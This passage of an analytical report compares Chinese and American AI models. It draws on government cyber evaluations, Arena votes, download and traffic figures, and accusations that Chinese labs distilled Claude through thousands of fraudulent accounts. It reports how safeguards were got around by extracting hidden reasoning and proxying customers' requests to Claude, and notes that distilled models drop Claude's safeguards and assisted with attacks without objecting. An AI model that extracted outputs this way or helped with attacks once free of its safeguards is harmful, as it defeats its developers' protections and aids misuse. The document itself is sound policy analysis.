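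The change from eight months behind to six is weak evidence of rapid catching up. Outside cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on every benchmark they shared. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst benchmarks, and add a new cyber test. These changes may explain some of the two-month difference.

### Whether Chinese models cost less

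In 2025 CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 on CAISI's 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35 per cent less on average. In 2026, however, DeepSeek's V4 cost less than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

Both results depend heavily on the American model used for comparison. In its 2025 announcement, CAISI did not name this model and said only that it performed at a similar level. For V4, CAISI ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find the cheapest American substitute for V4, but it excludes the larger models that V4 resembles in DeepSeek's own report.

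| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, stored from earlier | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much for new input but less for everything else. If both models used the same number of tokens, V4 would be cheaper on any task where the output was at least as long as the new input. But the models use different numbers of tokens, so CAISI measured the full cost of each task. It counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its method for calculating cost could not yet handle that test's scoring. It excluded ARC-AGI-2 because the run with GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems.

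UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro with a more expensive model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and got a very different result. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. In a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A customer could therefore save a great deal by switching from Opus to V4, but might save little or nothing by switching from GPT-5.4 mini. Both institutes used the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from what it costs to run the models.

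These comparisons do not show that DeepSeek's models became cheaper relative to American ones between 2025 and 2026, because the benchmarks and the models on both sides had changed.

### Cyber ability

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. They used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, and a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines figures from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) with more exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

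| Measure | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the top level | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven. The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no active defenders. The institutes tested the American models with their usual safeguards switched off, so those scores reflect what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

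Small differences in such scores are not reliable. CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2, published the same month, gives the model 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench instead of 24.4. K3's 44-point deficit is far too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

UK AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model in this area. UK AISI gives the longer test less weight because it has fewer such tests. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on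 a different set of tasks, which makes the four-month figure for short tasks more convincing.

The estimate is weak evidence of whether Chinese models would keep up with later American advances. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No open model had matched them when the institute made the comparison.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published an assessment of its cyber ability on 17 September. CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model in this area, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, consider GLM-5.3 similar in ability to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models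 closed, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a rival's open model. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement, with GLM-5.3 showing more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

Epoch AI's October estimate is less favourable to GLM-5.3 than UK AISI's July estimate. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index and scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. This does not necessarily mean that the gap widened after July, because the two organisations used different tests.

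A low cyber score may also be deliberate. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities by removing attack material from its training. As more developers do this, cyber scores will become a worse guide to a model's general capability.

CAISI has generally found Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones, although GLM-5.2 resisted better than other Chinese models in some tests.

### How far to trust CAISI

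CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement of the 2025 results describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI's scores are more trustworthy than the political statements published with them. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support this for cyber tasks but not for general knowledge, where V3.1 was about one point behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro.

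CAISI has also published results that do not suit its government. It found V4 cheaper than the closest American model on most benchmarks, and it said a Chinese model was probably the best open model in the world. These findings make deliberate bias less likely, though they don't rule out subtler bias in the choice of tests.

That choice is harder to examine because outsiders cannot inspect the questions in PortBench or repeat the test, and PortBench is one of the three benchmarks that account for most of V4's deficit. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well. But CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluations that Chinese models were weakest in cyber tasks and software engineering, so even a set chosen in advance could favour American models. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help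 outsiders judge whether the test is fair.

A tester can also make an open model look worse by running it badly. *How far behind are open models?* warns that faults at outside hosting companies may exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 and GLM-5.2 by running them on servers it rented, with their developers' recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score for V4 and two of Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2. It also used Z.ai's instructions for the mathematics tests, because GLM-5.2's scores on them would otherwise have been 5 to 10 per cent lower.

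These checks are good evidence that the models ran properly on questions with short answers. They are weaker evidence for long tasks, where a model uses software tools over many steps and small faults can add up. CAISI gave every model the same simple set of tools, which makes the comparison consistent but may not suit them all equally. UK AISI also did not tune its setup to individual open models, and it says its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

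None of these precautions prevents the government from deciding which results the public sees. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had lost two leaders within a few months, one after four days in the job. He asked about press reports that officials had blocked it from publishing assessments, and complained that it no longer published its measurements of Chinese state narratives. Khanna belongs to the opposition party, and his letter relies on those press reports for the claim about blocked assessments. If the reports are right, the published evaluations may be accurate and still give a distorted picture, because nobody outside the government knows what the missing ones found.

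## Preference votes, downloads and paid use

Chinese models look stronger in records of what people choose than in government tests. In blind votes they come close to the best American models and sometimes beat them. People download Chinese open-weight models more than American ones, and in one week of July 2026 Chinese models handled more than half of the tokens that American firms used on a popular marketplace. But these choices depend on style, price and access as well as ability, and each record leaves out a large share of users.

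### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where anyone can compare models for free. A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards its ranking only if visitors cast them before seeing the names, so a company's reputation should not influence the vote.

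Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site calculates its ranking. Software gives each model a score and looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. If two models have scores A and B, then

chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B − A)/400</sup>)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models.

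Each score also has a margin of error. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on votes released in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 1,079 (interval 1,073 to 1,086) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 1,074 (1,067 to 1,082). LMArena treats models with overlapping intervals like these as tied. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, no Chinese model passed o3 until January 2026.

### The 2.7 per cent gap

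Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes from Arena's text ranking that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The table shows the report's figures for the best model from each country and a later result for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. The last column is calculated with Arena's formula.

| Ranking | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Chance that the American model wins |
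|---|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2025 | o1: 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1: 1,400 | 51% |
| Text, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview: 1,464 | 56% |
| Front-end code, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 1,631 | Kimi K3: 1,679 | 43% |

The American model's 39-point lead in March 2026 gave it a 56 per cent chance of winning against the Chinese model, so voters preferred it only slightly. That figure is more useful than the widely repeated one, which gives the lead as 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score. The percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every score, the lead would become 8.4 per cent without changing any model's chance of winning.

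In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end ranking, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Moonshot's previous model had been 18th. In the broader text ranking, K3 was in the top ten and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but not first, although some press coverage took the front-end result to mean that Arena's voters considered it the best model in the world. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that K3 had been available for only a few hours and that early results might overstate its reliability in real work. On 28 October, an American model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, led the text ranking with 1,528 points, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

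### Why votes show a smaller gap than hard tests

Most requests on Arena are probably too easy to separate the best models. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues collected up to January 2024, the average request was 95 tokens long and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. If voters split evenly on 90 of every 100 requests because both models answered them well, but always preferred the American model on the ten hardest, the American model would win 55 of the 100 votes. That is a lead of about 35 points on Arena's rating scale. A model could be far better at difficult work and still have a lead about as small as the one Stanford reported.

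Voters also judge what they can see at a glance, such as whether a web page looks good, and few will check a long proof or search a program for security holes. K3 led in front-end code in the same month that it fell far behind the leading American models in the government institutes' cyber tests, but the results don't conflict because they measure different skills.

A vote for the better of two answers also doesn't show whether either is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Arena's rankings are therefore fairly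 robust to rising expectations, but they cannot show whether two closely ranked models are both adequate for a job.

Developers can also tune their models to score well on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best score. When the researchers entered two slightly different versions of one model, their scores differed by 38 points, almost as much as the gap between the United States and China in March 2026. In another experiment, training a model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on a test made from Arena requests, but helped little with other tasks.

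These practices probably favoured American companies in early 2025. Singh and colleagues identified 27 privately tested versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March, but only one from Alibaba and one from the Chinese start-up StepFun. Most of the researchers worked at or with Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. Still, their findings suggest that private testing does not explain why Chinese models did so well in the votes of that period.

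Arena votes are also weak evidence of what Chinese users prefer. By January 2024, 77 per cent of Arena conversations were in English and only 5 per cent were in Chinese.

### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, counts each model's downloads. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on such sites rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, to about eleven times their January level. DeepSeek was little known before R1, so it started from a low base.

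*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and most of its popular models are small. One with 0.6 billion parameters had 108 million downloads by May 2026, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. Models with under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The Chinese lead in downloads is therefore mostly in small models that run on cheap hardware, and it is poor evidence about frontier models.

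Eight of the ten most downloaded open models with more than 250 billion parameters were Chinese in May 2026, and the other two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Part of the Chinese lead may come from a lack of alternatives, because American companies had published few recent models of that size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about half that size, had 37.8 million downloads, more than any of the ten.

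Models near the frontier do not always get many downloads. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10 per cent as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 per cent as many as gpt-oss, according to CAISI. Its successor, K2.5, did much better, with 11.7 million downloads by May.

People also train or adapt these models further to make new ones, called derivatives. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 per cent in January 2024. They left out repackaged copies and models with five downloads or fewer.

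Hugging Face download counts do not measure how many people use a model. The site counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends are still right because other records of use show the same shift.

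### Scientific papers by country

Scientific papers are a rare source of figures on model use by country. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for signs that researchers had used a language model in their work. Among papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44 per cent used OpenAI's GPT models and 22 per cent used Qwen. After adjusting for research field and other factors, Dunivin estimated that 37 per cent of such papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9 per cent of those with no apparent link to China.

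OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so researchers there have a practical reason to use domestic models. The 9 per cent is therefore the better sign of whether Chinese models appeal to people who can choose freely. That share is substantial, but far from the dominance that download counts suggest.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one connection and switch between them easily. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Lv's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Chinese models led American ones for a third week in a row. By mid-April, Chinese models accounted for 52 per cent of the tokens handled by the nine largest model developers on the site, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter*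 (2026).

Gordon (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that the five most used models and six of the top ten were Chinese at one point in mid-July. In one week that month, Chinese models accounted for 57 per cent of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter.

OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and Chinese models are usually cheaper. Gordon gives these prices for a million tokens of output:

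| Model | Price |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 |

(CAISI's comparison in May used a higher price for V4 Pro.)

Because of these differences, a model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. If American firms had bought 57 million output tokens from GLM-5.2 and 43 million from Fable 5, they would have paid about $250 for the Chinese model and $2,150 for the American one, so the Chinese model would have 57 per cent of the tokens but only about 10 per cent of the spending. Asplund estimated in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as cheap Chinese models took over more of its traffic. Token counts also favour models that write long chains of reasoning, since they use more tokens for the same job.

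The rankings also change quickly, since customers can switch models by editing a line of code. According to Lambert and Brand, DeepSeek's share of traffic among leading open models fell from 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent in January 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December, had 27.2 per cent by January.

OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. It does not record the traffic of companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. It also misses companies that run open models on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. The missing direct sales probably matter more, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn much more than the Chinese start-ups. But revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because their developers often earn nothing when someone else hosts them.

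### Companies that use Chinese models

Several American companies have described how they use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM, according to a June 2026 post by its chief executive. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for what its chief technology officer calls "lower-level work" in programming. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

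These examples show that large American companies find the models good enough for some paid work, but not how common such use is. Executives have a reason to talk about savings, but fear of political criticism may keep some companies quiet. Members of Congress are investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of Chinese models. Airbnb replied that it used only "a limited number", all open and run by approved providers based in the United States.

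### Use inside China

Most of these records leave out consumers in China, who mainly use models through apps such as ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The main Doubao models are closed, so using the Doubao app adds nothing to Hugging Face's download counts, and conversations in the app don't pass through OpenRouter.

The apps' popularity is weak evidence of how Chinese models compare with American ones, because users of the apps cannot easily choose ChatGPT or Claude instead. Revenue is a poor measure of how many people use the apps, since most are free. Luong says the government also subsidises access to models.

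### Price, access and hidden use

Price and access explain much of the spread of Chinese models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi cost about a quarter as much, by Luong's figures. Coinbase and DoorDash both mention cost when they explain their choice of Chinese models. Ability still matters, because a cheap model doesn't save money if it fails at routine work. Chinese models are evidently now good enough for much ordinary work, though they may still be months behind on the hardest tasks.

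Many people probably use these models without knowing it. An Airbnb customer who asked for help in 2025 may have received an answer from Qwen, and programmers used Composer 2 before Cursor acknowledged that it was built on a Chinese model. A business can also rename a modified version of a model, or run the original on its own servers, without telling anyone. The number of people affected could be very large, but it can't be calculated from downloads or tokens.

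Hidden use also affects which models are worth studying for their values. Researchers usually test the large flagship models, but the most downloaded Chinese models are small versions of Qwen, which may answer differently. A company that adapts a model may change its answers further, so tests of the original may not describe what customers see.

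## Evidence that Chinese models learned from American ones

Several Chinese developers very probably trained their models on answers from American ones without permission. The best evidence comes from American companies' records of their own services. How much the Chinese models gained is far less certain, and several researchers outside those companies doubt that copying was the main cause of Chinese progress. Copying matters for values as well as abilities, because a model that learns from another's answers may also learn the judgments in them.

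### How one model learns from another

Distillation used to have a narrower meaning than it does today, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. The student, the model in training, learned to match the probability that a stronger model, the teacher, gave to every possible next token. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Today people usually mean that the student learns to predict text that the teacher wrote. Training then reduces

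−log q(t)

where t is the token the teacher actually chose. Suppose someone asks whether a plan is wise, and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40. The older method shows the student both numbers. The newer one shows it a single "yes" or "no", so the student needs many answers to learn how divided the teacher was. Outsiders can use only the newer method on models like Claude, because the companies' programming interfaces do not reveal enough for the older one, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out.

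A developer sends the teacher model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student model on the rest. The datasets can be small. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

Such data is an inexpensive way to get a model started on reasoning, or on a subject for which its developer has no good examples. It is much less useful for the reinforcement learning that follows, because the student model has to generate its own attempts at each problem, which takes most of the computing power. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation also can't copy a whole model, but can help developers speed up or skip some stages of development. Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University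 and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

### When copying is allowed

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Companies tend to tolerate academics who train on their models' answers for research, and some developers let anyone do this, as DeepSeek did with R1. The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

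OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Breaking that rule is a breach of contract. Toner thinks it could also count as improperly acquiring trade secrets if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a developer there needs a false identity or a middleman to use it.

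The White House makes roughly the same distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that it defends distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models but objects to covert distillation.

### What the companies' records show

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused the company of tricking OpenAI's service into revealing reasoning that it normally hides. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's published account of its training data suggests that this could have happened unintentionally, because the web pages it collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models.

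Anthropic later gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a far larger campaign by Alibaba. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a range that Interconnects suggested for the February figures.

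| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

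The token counts probably overstate how much distinct text Alibaba could train on, because a model working through a long task receives much of the same text again at every step. Even so, Alibaba seems to have collected far more than a normal fine-tuning dataset contains. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the material for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 models in February, before the exchanges in the table took place, so either the campaign began before May or Anthropic means later versions.

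Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also found that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, and that some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. Few ordinary customers would want that, but it makes good training data. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary customers switch quickly too.

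The September accusations went beyond training. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 accounts over ten days to send nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and return Claude's answers to them. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing something similar with selected users. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services may have been testing Claude some of the time. Tests on downloaded weights would not be affected.

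American officials have made broader accusations with less published evidence. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", Chiacu reported for Reuters. In September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy, CyberScoop reported.

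### How the accused replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, according to 林, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer questions that Bloomberg sent outside business hours.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by making a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The short gap is evidence against the idea that Fable explains most of K3. But Moonshot could still have fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers at a late stage, which could be done in days, and the timing doesn't address the charge that it copied older Claude models.

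China's government has denied the accusations against the companies. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that they "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. The second point is partly right, since Thinking Machines used a Chinese model for Inkling, but that model's developer had published its weights. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) also complained about the lack of evidence for Kratsios's claim.

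Anthropic has a stake in these findings because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for export controls, which it says the February findings support. Outsiders cannot inspect its records. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity on their own services, and Toner calls the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong. It would be surprising if all these reports were wrong. Anthropic's records cannot show what the Chinese companies did with the answers.

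### Models that call themselves Claude

Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* and runs Interconnects, thinks this comes from fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a model trained on another model's text picks up phrases that recur in it, including the other model's name.

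A model trained on another model's outputs can learn to use that model's name. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, on R1's outputs, and one of them began a reply by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1. But the internet also contains many conversations that people have copied from ChatGPT and Claude, so a model could pick up either name in pretraining without anyone intending it. If a company's online service says it is Claude, Claude may really have written the reply. A developer can also find and delete Claude's name from the training data with a simple search, so a model that gets its own name right may still have learned from Claude.

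### Kimi K3's uneven abilities

Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks, and a model trained on those answers would not learn the skill.

This is the weakest evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was also weak at cyber tasks, though it had no need to get around Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's own research also points the other way, since it found that distilling a frontier model can improve a student model's cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about the subject.

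### Why it was probably not the main cause

Lambert argued in February that the distillation Anthropic had found was not crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Moonshot's and MiniMax's could have helped, since together they might contain ten times as many tokens as the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model that he worked on. But using such data well is itself a research problem. Training on some models' outputs makes a new model worse, and the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

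His estimate predates the Alibaba figures, which are about nine times as large as the February total. The new figures weaken the argument based on small numbers, at least for Qwen, but not the argument about reinforcement learning. Anthropic did find DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, which is one way a teacher model can influence reinforcement learning, though Lambert thinks these were small experiments.

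The Chinese companies' published methods are harder to explain by copying. R1-Zero, for example, improved at mathematics during a stage of training that used no solutions from a teacher model. K3 uses about three times as many active parameters as K2, so each token in its pretraining took about three times as much computation. A few billion tokens of Claude's answers cannot replace that computation. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that K3's performance can't be "explained away by distillation", according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. His concession is more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot, which makes K3.

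Others expect that Chinese companies could manage without learning from American models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access would not slow them much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt start-ups more than large companies, which have plenty of their own data. But Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

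A developer could largely settle the question by training the same base model twice with the same computing power, once with the teacher model's answers and once without, and comparing the results. Moonshot or Alibaba could do this easily but have little reason to publish the outcome. Outsiders could get part of the answer by watching what happens when American companies block access. If distillation drives Chinese progress, the capability lag should grow within a few months of a successful block, and it should grow most in the subjects that the distillers had targeted.

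The public cannot use Anthropic's Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them. Yet its staff consider Z.ai's GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview in cyber ability. Z.ai may have learned from weaker Claude models, but it apparently reached this level without distilling Mythos Preview.

### Whether values travel too

If Chinese models learned from Claude and ChatGPT, they may have adopted some of those models' judgments about what is fair, polite or dangerous. This is one possible reason Chinese models answer some surveys much as Americans do. But training on internet text, much of it American, could produce the same resemblance without distillation.

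The clearest evidence on whether such behaviour spreads to models trained on another model's output comes from a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with a stock pro-government reply, although three American models did not treat them as harmful. They then gave the prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts, or about 15 to 30, produced a refusal or stock reply, and most of those were about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The smaller models had learned R1's mathematics and programming from about 800,000 examples but almost none of its political censorship, probably because few of the examples were political.

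In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately added political examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers added, the model gave censored responses to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, to 95.5 per cent. When the ten examples were identical refusals instead of stock answers, the figure was 98.5 per cent.

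The student's other abilities changed little. Trained with 30 censored examples, it scored 81.2 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6 per cent without them, and its scores on two other tests were slightly higher with the examples. However, it also censored political topics that the examples did not cover, and it began to answer some science questions without reasoning first. Its base model, Qwen, is Chinese and may already have had some political training, so an American base model might need more than 30 examples.

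Both results suggest that a student learns the judgments in its training examples, not its teacher's whole outlook. A Chinese company that collects Claude's answers about programming would therefore get few of Claude's views on politics or family life. It may also get little of Claude's caution. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to distilled models, and K3 helped the government testers develop attacks and raised no objections. A company that wants a capable model has good reason to discard the answers in which Claude refused.

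A company that trains its model on another model's answers also chooses what to ask for. Some of the accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use Claude's answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

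## Why model values can now be compared across countries

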